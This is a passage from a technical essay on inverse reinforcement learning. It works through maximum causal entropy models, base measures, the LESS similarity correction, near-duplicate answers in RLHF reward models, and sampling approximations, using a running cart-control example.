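The formula treats luck as something the demonstrator can choose. In an example that Gleave and Toyer adapt from Ziebart's thesis, an agent can reach a goal in two safe steps or try a one-step shortcut that fails half the time. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and failing gives −100. If the first step is undiscounted, the trajectory in which the shortcut succeeds has weight ½·e, while the safe route has weight exp(γ) because its reward comes a step later. The successful shortcut is therefore more probable than the safe route when γ is below about 0.31, even though trying the shortcut has an expected return of −49.5.

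Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, removed this flaw by changing which randomness counts. Causal entropy adds up the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts, and leaves out the randomness of the environment. Maximising it subject to the feature match gives a recursion, which in discounted form is

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·E[V(s′)],

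V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a),

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

This is value iteration with the maximum over actions replaced by a smooth version, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The average over outcomes is now inside the exponential, so bad outcomes are weighted by their probability, and the agent in the example almost never takes the shortcut. The policy π, called the soft-optimal policy, is the unique policy that maximises return plus an entropy bonus. In deterministic environments it produces the same trajectory distribution as the 2008 formula. Ziebart and colleagues also proved that the maximum causal entropy distribution has the smallest worst-case prediction loss among predictors given only the dynamics and the feature expectations.

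V covers all the ways of continuing from a state, including the second-best ones, whereas some earlier models scored each action by only the best plan that could follow it. Ziebart and colleagues showed why this matters with an example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which begin on the same road. The earlier models give the separate route a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each, and the split changes on the return journey. The soft-optimal policy gives each route a probability of one third.

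The 2010 paper solves the recursion in closed form for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. If the cart with q = r = 1 has its costs multiplied by 100 and runs for a long time, the soft-optimal action at distance x from the target is normally distributed around the optimal action, −0.618x, with a standard deviation of 0.044 at every distance. An observer who trusted this model could average enough actions to recover the gain of 0.618, and from it the ratio q/r = 1. The one per cent tolerance that allowed ratios from 0.67 to 1.58 does not apply, because under this model the demonstrator's errors average out to zero.

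### One distribution, many rewards

The maximum entropy principle selects a single distribution over behaviour, but several rewards may still produce it. For example, under the shaped cost from the first section, x² − 2xa, each gain k has a total cost of J(k) + 1 instead of J(k). The extra 1 scales the numerator and the normaliser by the same factor, which cancels, so the original and shaped costs give identical probabilities.

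Snoswell and colleagues write that their formulation leads to a unique set of reward parameters, but this is true only if no weighted combination of the features has the same total on every trajectory. Suppose an analyst adds x·a to the cart's features, x² and a². The total of a² + 2xa is −1 for every gain between 0 and 2, so the analyst can add any multiple of a² + 2xa to the cost without changing the fit.

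If the form of the reward is unrestricted, it is trivial to find one that fits the demonstrator's policy perfectly. Rawat and Rust observe that an analyst can set the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. Then V is zero in every state, the recursion holds, and the soft-optimal policy is the demonstrator's own. This reward generally differs from the true one by a shaping term, and the difference matters once the dynamics change. The identifiability theorems address which of these differences extra assumptions can remove.

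### What the normaliser does with near-ties

A simpler version of the cart shows how near-optimal alternatives enter the calculation. Suppose the demonstrator picks one gain at the start of each run, with probability density

p(k) = exp(−βJ(k)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−βJ(k)) dk over gains from 0 to 2.

The number β sets how consistently the demonstrator picks good gains. At β = 0 every gain is equally likely, and as β grows the density concentrates around the best one.

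With the quadratic approximation from the first section, J(k) ≈ J(k*) + ½·J″·(k − k*)², the density is a normal curve with variance 1/(βJ″). For q = r = 1 and β = 100, βJ″ is about 613 and the standard deviation is about 0.040. The integral is

Z ≈ exp(−βJ(k*)) · √(2π/(βJ″)),

and substituting it into the density gives

log p(k) ≈ −β·(J(k) − J(k*)) + ½·log(βJ″/2π).

The first part is a penalty proportional to the regret of the demonstrated gain. The second is the volume term, which depends on the reward but not on the demonstration. A flat cost curve has a small J″, so many gains are nearly optimal and the probability is spread thinly across them. Even the exact optimum is then a less probable choice than it would be under a sharply curved cost.

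The model excludes the zero reward without a margin. Under the zero reward, every gain from 0 to 2 has a density of 0.5. Under q = r = 1 with β = 100, the density at 0.618 is 9.9, so an observed gain of 0.618 favours that reward over the zero reward by a factor of about 20.

The table applies the formula to an observed gain of 0.618 under three values of q/r, with r = 1 and β = 100. The lowest and highest values of q/r are the limits that a one per cent tolerance allowed.

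| Ratio q/r | Penalty for regret | Volume term | Density at k = 0.618 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 1.22 | 2.24 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.29 | 9.9 |
| 1.58 | 2.25 | 2.37 | 1.1 |

A tolerance treats all ratios inside the range alike and rules out all others. Under the Boltzmann model, the likelihood falls gradually instead, and the ratio of 1.58 has about a ninth of the likelihood of a ratio of 1. The penalties at the two ends of the range differ because one per cent of the minimum cost is a larger amount at one end than at the other.

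With one parameter, the volume term hardly varies across these rewards, but its effect grows with the number of parameters. With many parameters, the term is ½ log det(βH/2π), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If one reward has half the curvature of another in each of ten directions, the density at its optimum is 1/32 as high.

The demonstrator's expected behaviour also changes with the number of carts. With β = 100, a single cart has an 84% chance of a regret below 0.01. Ten carts with separate gains have a 0.4% chance of a combined regret below 0.01, because mediocre combinations of gains far outnumber excellent ones.

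### How much volume each region counts for

Integrating over gains requires a rule for how much each region counts, and the density above gives equal widths of k equal weight. An engineer might find ratios more natural, and count the step from 0.3 to 0.6 as equal to the step from 0.6 to 1.2. Weighting gains evenly in log k in this way makes the density per unit of gain proportional to exp(−βJ(k))/k.

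The extra factor 1/k makes small gains more probable. At the new peak the slope of J must equal −1/(βk), so the peak moves by approximately −1/(βJ″k*). For β = 10 this is −0.026, which puts the most probable gain near 0.592 although the reward and β are the same as before. For β = 100 the shift is only −0.0026, so the rule matters less when the demonstrator is more consistent.

The rule is called the base measure. In a finite problem it is easy to overlook, since counting each action once seems natural. But Kang gives a bound showing that the soft value V exceeds the value of the best action by at most the logarithm of the number of actions, and that allowance grows without limit as an analyst divides a continuous dial into finer settings. Continuous formulations avoid this by stating a base measure explicitly. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) writes the soft-optimal policy as

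π(a | s) = π₀(a | s)·exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), with V(s) = log ∫ exp(Q(s, a))·π₀(a | s) da,

where π₀ is the base density. In this form the entropy bonus becomes a penalty for departing from π₀. *A Fisher-Rao gradient flow for entropy-regularised Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2023) likewise makes a reference measure part of the problem's definition, and relies on the KL penalty to ensure that an optimal policy exists in general continuous spaces.

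Changing units does less harm than changing from k to log k. Measuring the gain as a percentage multiplies every width by 100, and this factor cancels in the normaliser. It doesn't cancel if trajectories differ in their number of steps, because each additional continuous action contributes another factor of 100.

Units also matter if the analyst fixes the amount of randomness and lets β adjust. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common practice of tuning the entropy bonus until the policy's entropy reaches a target, often the negative of the number of action dimensions. For a single normally distributed action, a target of −1 means a standard deviation of 0.089 in whatever unit the action is measured in, so the same target allows errors of 0.089 metres or 0.089 centimetres. *Decoupling regularization from the action space* (2024) argues that changing units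 should not change the optimal policy, and shows that standard entropy methods are not robust to changes in the action space. Entropy also has a stronger effect in states with more actions, which is one reason for methods that correct for similar options.

The demonstrations do not require a uniform base measure. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (2019) calls the uniform choice "less obvious" when the action space is large or has many dimensions. Snoswell and colleagues show that relative entropy IRL, an alternative method, is the same model with a baseline policy built into the reference distribution. For speed, the taxi study normalised over only a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which amounts to giving all other routes a base measure of zero.

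The analyst must also decide what counts as one option. When the cart has one gain per run, each action is a fixed fraction of the distance to the target, so errors shrink as the cart gets closer. The soft-optimal policy samples a new action at each step, and its errors stay the same size. Both are Boltzmann models with the same costs and β, but they predict visibly different movements near the target.

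### Reward scale and consistency

The likelihood depends on β and the reward only through their product, so no amount of data on a cart operator's gains can separate the two. An operator with q = r = 1 and β = 100 has the same distribution over gains as one with q = r = 10 and β = 10. The second operator cares ten times as much about the task, but their choices are a tenth as sensitive to differences in reward.

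Economists explain variation in choices differently. In their random utility models, the decision-maker always picks the best option, but each option's value includes a shock that only the decision-maker can see. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the chance of picking an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/σ), where σ is the scale of the shocks. Kang proves that for finite action sets this model and the entropy model imply the same behaviour when the shock scale and the entropy weight are both set to 1. This conventional setting fixes the units of the inferred reward.

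An analyst can choose a more meaningful unit by fixing one weight. Ziebart and colleagues expressed the taxi drivers' penalties in seconds by setting the penalty for interstate driving to match a speed of 65 miles per hour. In those units, each additional road segment added a penalty of 1.4 seconds, on top of the penalties for distance and turns. Ratios between weights are meaningful in any units, but an analyst can compare the sizes of two people's fitted rewards only by assuming that both people are equally consistent.

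Fixing β as well can slightly distort the estimated ratio. With a single observed gain of 0.618 and β = 100, the most likely ratio is about 1.01 if the analyst sets r = 1, and about 0.98 if the analyst sets q = 1. Raising the ratio sharpens the cost curve in the first case and flattens it in the second, so the volume term shifts the estimate in opposite directions. The discrepancy disappears if the fit can adjust both weights freely and the demonstrator's gains vary from run to run.

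If the demonstrator's choices never vary, the fit has no finite solution. For example, if the demonstrator always uses a gain of 0.618, no spread-out distribution of gains can match the demonstrator's feature totals, because every other gain has a higher cost under q = r = 1. The likelihood therefore keeps rising as the weights grow. The 2010 derivation excludes this case by assuming a distribution that gives every option some probability. An analyst can also add a penalty on large weights, which then determines their scale.

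### How well the model fits human error

The model's main advantage is that it gives every demonstration a nonzero probability. In the taxi study, its most likely route matched at least 90% of the distance driven on 53% of held-out trips. Maximum margin planning did so on 47%, and the better of two versions of the model that scores each action by the best plan that follows it did so on 51%. The improvements were statistically significant on a test set of 7,403 trips by working drivers.

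In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues tested robustness to mistakes more directly. They took an optimal controller for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its actions, and recorded five runs of 100 steps. Maximum margin planning learned a cost function whose optimal controller performed poorly, because no cost function made the noisy behaviour optimal. The optimal controller for the cost function learned by maximum causal entropy did at least as well as the demonstrations, which their theory guarantees for quadratic costs. But the mistakes were random noise around an optimal policy, which is close to what the model assumes.

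People often make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose an operator's true ratio is 1.58, but a badly tuned controller always produces a gain of 0.618, about one per cent worse than optimal. After one run with β = 100, the true ratio has about a ninth of the likelihood of a ratio of 1. After ten identical runs, it has less than a billionth. Because the model treats the runs as independent, it counts one persistent bias as ten separate pieces of evidence for the wrong reward.

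A larger bias can reverse the sign of a weight. The operator who overshoots the target has a gain of 1.2. If the weights are unconstrained, the fit can make this gain exactly optimal with q = 7.2 and r = −1, which implies that the operator enjoys effort. Requiring both weights to be positive prevents this result, but it relies on the analyst already knowing that people dislike effort.

Two reviews from August 2026 question the assumptions behind the model. Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why people would value the entropy of their own choices. They prefer the account based on private shocks, but they describe the Gumbel distribution as restrictive and say that shocks are assumed to be independent over time for computational convenience. One alternative they discuss derives the same choice probabilities from the cost of gathering information, but only for a single decision.

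Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, review the evidence on how people choose routes and daily activities. The recursion requires the state to contain everything that affects the traveller's next decision, and they note that this can fail because of memory, habitual plans and information that the analyst cannot see. If a commuter takes the old route out of habit, an analyst using the model may wrongly infer that the commuter values that route's features. Tran and colleagues also describe models in which the scale of the shocks varies from place to place, which can represent a driver who is careless on familiar roads and careful elsewhere.

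These reviews identify ways the assumptions can fail, but they do not measure how much these failures distort an inferred reward. Tran and colleagues note that testing on held-out trips measures only prediction, and that checking whether a method recovers preferences requires interventions or data generated from known preferences. They find that transport studies still offer limited evidence from actual interventions. The Boltzmann model is therefore much better supported for predicting behaviour in familiar conditions than for inferring what people want.

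Another difficulty is that a model with independent shocks for each route treats errors on overlapping routes as unrelated, even though a driver who misjudges the traffic on one bridge misjudges every route that crosses it.

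## Weighting alternatives by how similar they are

The Boltzmann model inherits its treatment of overlapping options from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. Luce gave each option s a positive value v(s) and made the probability of choosing it from a set A equal to

v(s) / (the sum of v(t) over every option t in A).

If v is the exponential of the reward, this is the Boltzmann model. The odds of choosing option s over option t are v(s)/v(t), regardless of which other options are available. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

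The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1960 why Luce's rule fails when some options are near copies of each other. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, give a version with buses and a train. Suppose a traveller picks a bus over the train 60% of the time and doesn't care what colour the bus is. If two more buses are added that differ only in colour, the traveller should still take the train 40% of the time and each bus 20%. Luce's rule instead keeps the odds between any one bus and the train at 3 to 2, so the train's share falls to 2/(3 + 3 + 3 + 2), or 18%, less than half of what it was.

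Economists call this the duplicates problem. It is worse in a continuous space, where every trajectory has infinitely many near copies. The number counted in each region depends on the analyst's base measure, which may be unrelated to what the demonstrator cares about.

### The attribute rule

Gul and colleagues solve the problem by splitting each choice into two steps. The decision-maker picks an attribute, such as "bus" or "train", and then picks one of the options that have it. Each attribute x has a value w(x), and each option s has it with some intensity η(x, s), which is zero if the option lacks it. The probability of choosing s from A is

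Σₓ [w(x) / total value of the attributes present in A] · [η(x, s) / total intensity of x in A].

If "bus" has a value of 3, "train" has a value of 2 and the intensities are equal, the probability of choosing the train stays at 40% no matter how many buses there are. If no two options share an attribute, the formula reduces to Luce's rule.

Options can also overlap partially. In another of their examples, one airline flies to two destinations, and two smaller airlines fly to one each. A traveller who likes both destinations equally and doesn't care about the airline picks the large airline over either small one 75% of the time. When all three are available, the traveller picks the large airline 50% of the time, because it splits each route evenly with one rival. Luce's rule would give it 60%.

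In this theory, attributes depend on the decision-maker. Two buses are duplicates if swapping one for the other never changes how often the person picks anything else, so buses of different colours are not duplicates for a traveller who cares about colour. Gul and colleagues prove that, given a sufficiently rich variety of options, an observer can work out the attributes and their values from choice frequencies alone. A handful of demonstrations provides far less data than this requires.

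### From buses to trajectories

*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) adapted this idea to the paths of people and robots. LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections", treats the features φ(ξ) of a trajectory ξ as the trajectory's attribute, and the exponential of the reward as that attribute's value.

If several trajectories have exactly the same features, the attribute rule divides the probability of those features equally among them. A trajectory that shares its features with n(ξ) trajectories, counting itself, therefore has

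P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / n(ξ).

In a continuous space exact matches are rare, so LESS replaces the count with a sum of similarities:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(φ(ξ))) / ∫ s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

The similarity s is 1 when two trajectories have identical features and falls towards 0 as their features become more different. The integral measures how densely trajectories are packed around the given one in feature space.

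The poster for LESS illustrates this with one route that passes an obstacle on the left and three similar routes that pass it on the right. If all four have the same reward, the Boltzmann model gives each a probability of 1/4. Under LESS, the left route has a density of 1 and each right route has a density of about 3. Their weights are 1, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3, which add up to 2, so the left route has a probability of 1/2 and each right route has 1/6.

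LESS measures how similar the alternatives are to each other, whereas loss-scaled margins depend on how similar each alternative is to the demonstration. With loss-scaled margins, the demonstration has to outscore closer alternatives by a smaller amount.

### Choosing the bandwidth

A common choice for s is the Gaussian kernel,

s(φ, φ′) = exp(−‖φ − φ′‖² / (2σ²)),

where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two trajectories can be and still count as similar. At a distance of one bandwidth the similarity is 0.61, and at three it is 0.01.

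To see how much this matters, suppose the four routes differ in a single feature. The left route is at −1 and the right routes are at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. With equal rewards, LESS gives the left route these probabilities:

| Bandwidth σ | Probability of the left route |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 10 | 25% |

If the kernel is so narrow that each route resembles only itself, or so wide that all the routes resemble each other, every route has the same density and LESS reduces to the Boltzmann model.

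The rule printed in the LESS paper for choosing σ seems to have a mistake. It picks the bandwidth that makes the sampled trajectories most likely under a density estimated from the same samples. For n samples with d features, the objective is

Σᵢ log[(1/n) · Σⱼ K(φᵢ − φⱼ)],

where K is the kernel scaled to have a total volume of one. The inner sum includes j = i, so each sample counts towards its own density and contributes 1/(2πσ²)^(d/2), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. The objective therefore has no maximum, and an optimiser that follows it will shrink the bandwidth until the correction disappears. A manual page for statistical software, R Documentation's *fkden {evmix}*, warns about the same degeneracy.

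The standard solution is to leave each sample out when estimating its own density. A very small bandwidth then gives every isolated sample a density close to zero, which the logarithm penalises heavily. *On the Relationship Between Stability of Extreme Order Statistics and Convergence* (Broniatowski, Deheuvels and Devroye, 1989) traces this solution to work from the 1970s and shows that it can fail when the data have long tails, because the most extreme samples influence the bandwidth too much.

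This matters because LESS is meant to protect isolated options. In the four-route example, the leave-one-out rule must fit the left route using kernels centred about two units away. The resulting bandwidth is 1.14, which gives the left route a probability of only 39%. Barnard, in *Maximum Leave-one-out Likelihood for Kernel Density Estimation*, found another weakness in tests on speech data, where methods with one bandwidth for the whole space did badly because the scale of the data varied from region to region.

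With a wide bandwidth, adding a poor option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose a left and a right route have equal rewards and nothing in common, so each has a 50% chance. Now add a route that has a similarity of 0.9 to the right one but a reward that is lower by 3. Almost nobody would take it, yet it nearly doubles the density around the right route, and the left route's probability rises to 64%. This can't happen under the attribute rule, since Gul and colleagues prove that every attribute rule is a random utility model, and in such models an extra option never makes an existing one more popular. To avoid the problem, the bandwidth has to be small enough that the reward hardly changes within it.

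### What the correction does to the cart

Suppose the cart's operator picks one gain per run, and the features are the total squared distance and the total squared effort. As the gain k varies, these two totals trace out a curve. With a narrow kernel, the density at a point on the curve is high where the totals change slowly with k and low where they change quickly. Dividing by the density gives

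p(k) ∝ exp(−βJ(k)) · ℓ(k),

where ℓ(k) is the length of curve covered per unit of gain. LESS has in effect chosen a base measure, under which equal lengths of the feature curve count equally.

This removes one of the arbitrary choices in the Boltzmann model. Spacing the alternatives evenly in k gives the same probabilities as spacing them evenly in log k, because the density cancels the effect of the spacing. But the result now depends on the units of the features. With q = r = 1 and β = 10, the most probable gain is 0.586. If a change of units multiplies the effort values by ten, and the effort weight is divided by ten to keep the reward unchanged, the most probable gain becomes 0.642.

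The correction hardly changes what we can infer about the reward from a single observed gain. With an observed gain of 0.618 and β = 100, a ratio q/r of 1.58 has 12% of the likelihood of a ratio of 1, compared with 11% under the Boltzmann model. For a ratio of 0.67, the figure is 24%, compared with 28% under the Boltzmann model. The effect is small because the gain is continuous and its near-optimal values are spread fairly evenly, so there is little crowding to correct.

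With ten carts, the Boltzmann model with β = 100 gave only a 0.4% chance of a combined regret below 0.01. But the reward depends only on two combined totals, and many combinations of gains produce the same totals. LESS counts each set of combinations with the same totals roughly once. For a small tolerance ε, the volume of ε-optimal gains grows like ε⁵, while the area of ε-optimal totals grows like ε^1.5. If the kernel is narrow enough to separate totals this close together, LESS raises the chance of a combined regret below 0.01 to about 43%.

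The right model depends on where the operator's errors come from. LESS fits an operator who compares overall outcomes and doesn't mind which cart does what. If the operator's hand instead slips independently on each of ten dials, the Boltzmann model fits better, because there are more mediocre combinations of settings than excellent ones and it correctly counts them all. The duplicates problem concerns deliberate choice, and I don't think it applies to clumsiness.

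### Learning too much from sparse regions

A learner with the wrong density also misjudges how much a demonstration reveals. In the four-route example, the learner might be deciding between a reward that gives the left side an advantage of 1 and a reward that gives the right side the same advantage.

Under LESS, observing the left route multiplies the odds that the person prefers the left by e, or about 2.7, and observing a right route shifts the odds toward the right by the same factor. Under the Boltzmann model, the left route has a probability of e/(e + 3) = 0.475 if the person prefers the left and 1/(1 + 3e) = 0.109 if the person prefers the right, so observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the left by 4.4. Observing a right route multiplies the odds in favour of the right by only 1.7.

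If people choose as LESS describes, a Boltzmann learner learns too much from demonstrations in sparse regions and too little from those in dense regions. It predicts that most people will go right because there are more routes there, so it treats going right as weak evidence of a preference and going left as strong evidence.

How much we learn from observing the left route depends on how its probability differs between the two rewards, so its low probability under the Boltzmann model doesn't by itself explain the effect. The effect can even reverse. Suppose we add ten similar routes through the middle, and the reward that favours the left favours the middle equally. Observing the left route now multiplies the odds by only 1.6 under the Boltzmann model, compared with 2.0 under LESS, because even with the reward that favours the left, the Boltzmann model predicts that most people would take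 one of the ten middle routes.

### Testing LESS on people and a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people for a web study of how people choose routes. In the test condition, 37 of them chose between one left route and three similar right routes, and 41% chose left. The Boltzmann model predicted 23% and LESS predicted 47.5%. Both predictions are consistent with a slight preference for the right. If 47.5% of people would choose the left route over a single right route, adding two similar right routes lowers the left route's predicted share to 23% under the Boltzmann model. Under LESS the share stays at 47.5%, because LESS treats the three right routes as one.

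The result favours LESS, but the sample is small. With 37 people, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 57%, which excludes the Boltzmann prediction by only a few points. People also picked from a short menu with an obvious cluster, so the study is closer to Debreu's buses than to a continuous space. It supports the claim that people group similar routes together, but it can't show that a Gaussian kernel over an analyst's features groups routes correctly when there are infinitely many of them.

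The team tested inference in simulations, where the true reward is known. They generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, and in each case the learner whose model matched the demonstrator inferred the reward best. LESS is therefore the better tool if people behave as it describes rather than as the Boltzmann model does, so the case for using it still depends on the evidence about people.

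The last experiment used demonstrations from 12 people on a robot arm with seven joints. In a task involving a laptop, LESS gave steadier inferences than the Boltzmann model when the learner had one demonstration and between 10 and 100 sampled trajectories to represent all the alternatives. Its inferences were less steady when the learner pooled all the demonstrations. Steadiness is a weak test, since a method that always returned the same reward would be perfectly steady. The experiment couldn't measure accuracy because nobody knew the 12 people's true rewards.

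All three experiments depend on the features. Gul and colleagues argue that whether options are duplicates depends on what the person cares about, but LESS requires the analyst to decide this in advance. If the three right routes differ in something the analyst didn't measure, such as how close they pass to a dog, LESS merges options that the person sees as distinct. If the analyst includes an irrelevant feature, duplicates can look different.

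### Near-duplicates in language-model training

Direct tests of LESS since 2020 seem scarce. The closest later work is on language models, where developers fit a reward model to people's choices between answers, usually with Luce's rule.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) showed that duplicates can reverse what such a model learns. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, collecting short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. Simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they saw one answer from each model or one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. A reward model trained on the pairs correctly scored the GPT-4 answers higher, but one trained on the sets of four scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher.

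As with the buses, the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, so each is chosen about 23% of the time, while the single GPT-3.5 answer is chosen 30% of the time. Under Luce's rule, these frequencies imply that the GPT-3.5 answer has a higher reward than any of the GPT-4 answers. Xu and colleagues diagnosed this failure but left designing a better algorithm to others.

In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proposed such a weighting for paired comparisons. They proved that the standard method, a regularised maximum-likelihood fit, can change its rewards substantially when someone adds a near copy of an existing answer. This happens even with pairs because annotators disagree, so no single reward fits them all. The fit has to compromise, and each extra copy pulls the compromise towards comparisons that involve it.

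Procaccia and colleagues' remedy is to weight each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one example, the space is a unit square with answers at three corners, and the answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. Adding a near copy at (0.9, 1) gives the two a combined weight of 0.42 and barely changes the other weights. They proved that a fit with these weights is robust to near copies, as long as similar answers have similar rewards for every annotator.

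In a small case study, language models wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated annotators who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. Adding near copies changed the standard method's top-rated topic from romance to art, while the weighted method's average ratings stayed roughly the same. Procaccia and colleagues caution that they built this case to show the problem, so it doesn't indicate how common near copies are in practice.

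Their weights need no bandwidth, which avoids the problem with LESS's kernel, but the analyst has to set the boundary of the space of possible answers. An answer near the boundary can have a large weight just because much of the space beyond it is empty. Both studies used simulated annotators, so they support the principle of discounting copies but add no evidence about how people choose trajectories.

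### Options the demonstrator never considered

Similarity weighting assumes that the demonstrator considered every alternative in the normaliser. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines what happens when this assumption is false. In its example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

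The cart has the same problem. Suppose its motor can't exceed a gain of 0.5, and an operator with a true ratio of 1 runs it at that limit. An observer who doesn't know about the limit and assumes the operator is exactly optimal will infer a ratio of 0.5.

LESS can make this mistake worse. Suppose a person takes one of the three right routes because they never noticed the left one. Their choice is then no evidence of which side they prefer, so the odds should not change. A Boltzmann learner multiplies the odds in favour of the right by 1.7, and a LESS learner by 2.7. LESS limits the influence of options that have many copies, but the overlooked left route has no copies, so it keeps its full weight.

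Freedman and colleagues measured how much a robot's performance suffers when it is wrong about which options a person has. They used four grid worlds where simulated people crossed or avoided lava, and drew both the person's real options and the robot's assumed options at random. They then compared the robot's performance with that of a robot that knew the real options. The median regret, or loss in performance, was zero for every kind of error. When the person's options included the best route and the robot assumed some extra ones, the robot did very slightly better on average than with the correct set.

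The worst results came when the two sets only partly overlapped and the best route was in the robot's set alone. The average regret was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's set contained all of the person's options as well as the better route they lacked. A few very bad cases drove the higher average, including one with a regret of 24.7. In such cases, the person's best available route can be the worst one in the robot's set, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long routes.

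Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that the random sets are unrealistic, so they also tested one plausible human bias. Their simulated person considered only routes that end at the goal, while the robot assumed that stopping elsewhere was also an option. Every route to the goal crossed lava, so the person demonstrated a long route that crossed some of it. The robot learned a badly wrong reward, with a regret of 0.67.

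Their tentative advice is to assume too many options rather than too few, because a set that contains all of the person's real options includes the ones they rejected as worse. A larger set also gives a learner that uses the Boltzmann model more near copies, whose influence LESS can reduce. Neither model can distinguish options the person rejected from options they never thought of.

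## Estimating the alternatives from samples

In a continuous space, the Boltzmann model's normaliser is an integral over every option. With one cart, a thousand evenly spaced gains between 0 and 2 are enough to compute it accurately, but ten carts with separate gains would need 10³⁰ points on the same grid. The recursion for the soft-optimal policy has the same problem because it needs a value for every state. One simulated robot arm in this literature has a 26-dimensional state, so even ten grid points per dimension would mean 10²⁶ states. The exact calculation also requires known dynamics, which are rarely available for a robot that touches things. The learner has to repeat this calculation every time it adjusts the reward.

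Except with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where the closed form applies, researchers approximate the integral.

### Looking only near the demonstration

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, considered only the alternatives close to what the demonstrator did. Write u for the list of all the actions in a demonstration and r(u) for the total reward of the resulting path. Let g be the gradient of r at u, and H the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a nearby list of actions ũ, a Taylor expansion gives

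r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + (ũ − u)·g + ½(ũ − u)ᵀH(ũ − u).

The exponential of this quadratic is a bell curve, whose integral has an exact formula. Substituting it for the normaliser cancels r(u) and leaves

log P(u) ≈ ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of action values in the list. At a peak of the reward, H is negative definite, so the first term is a penalty for a demonstration that lies on a slope instead of at the top. The second is the volume term from the Boltzmann model. No planning is needed, because everything is evaluated at the demonstration itself.

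For the cart with β = 100 and an observed gain of 0.618, this formula gives densities of 2.3, 9.9 and 1.5 for q/r ratios of 0.67, 1 and 1.58. Expanding around each ratio's own best gain gave 2.8, 9.9 and 1.1. The local version is exact for a quadratic cost curve, but the cart's curve is not quite quadratic.

In Levine and Koltun's local method, a demonstration only has to be better than nearby trajectories. They give the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly but takes a poor route. In their navigation test, the local method converged to the right policy when the demonstrations were only locally optimal, while maximum entropy IRL on a grid never did, however many demonstrations it received. On a simulated arm, the grid method became intractable with more than two links.

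They also recorded sixteen 13-second examples of each of three driving styles in a continuous simulator. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the person in held-out examples. The learned tailgater matched the person less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 km/h.

The logarithm in the formula may be undefined if the demonstration is at a local minimum of the current reward. Levine and Koltun therefore start with an artificial feature that makes every demonstration a local maximum, and gradually reduce its weight to zero. Their method also requires smooth features, deterministic dynamics and a fixed number of steps.

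A more basic limitation is that the method ignores every other peak, so it can give a high likelihood to a reward under which some distant route is far better than the demonstrated one. If the demonstrator did compare routes, the method doesn't use the information in that choice.

### Drawing alternatives from a fixed distribution

Importance sampling can cover distant alternatives too. The learner draws M trajectories from a distribution q that it can sample, and uses

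Z = ∫ exp(r(τ)) dτ ≈ (1/M) · Σⱼ wⱼ, where wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ).

Dividing by q corrects for sampling some regions more often than others. Averaging the samples' features with the same weights gives the model's feature expectations, which the learner uses to compute the gradient of the likelihood.

*Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) applied this to a version of the maximum entropy problem in which the solution stays close to a baseline policy. The probability of a trajectory is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. The transition probabilities appear in both the target and the sampler, so they cancel, and the learner can work from recorded trajectories without a model of the dynamics.

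On a 50-by-50 grid, ten demonstrations and ten trajectories of random actions were enough to learn a reward similar to the true one. A competing method that first estimated the dynamics from random trajectories never learned that the goal was valuable. This result is weak evidence that ten samples would be enough in continuous spaces, where random actions can be much less likely to produce good trajectories.

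An obvious approach is to sample paths near the demonstration. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011) summed over 50 noisy variations of one demonstrated path. In each round they added the best path for the current cost to the set, much as Abbeel and Ng added policies to a list. They tested the method in one simulation of a moving point and called the results preliminary. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (2013) applied a related path-integral method to robot manipulation. It also required demonstrations to be only locally optimal and used a penalty on the weights to select features.

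Aghasadeghi and Bretl's sum does not divide by the sampler's density q, so q becomes an unintended base measure. Suppose the cart's demonstrator and the sampler both pick gains around 0.618 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The unweighted samples already match the demonstrator's feature totals, so the best-fitting cost is zero.

### How many samples are enough

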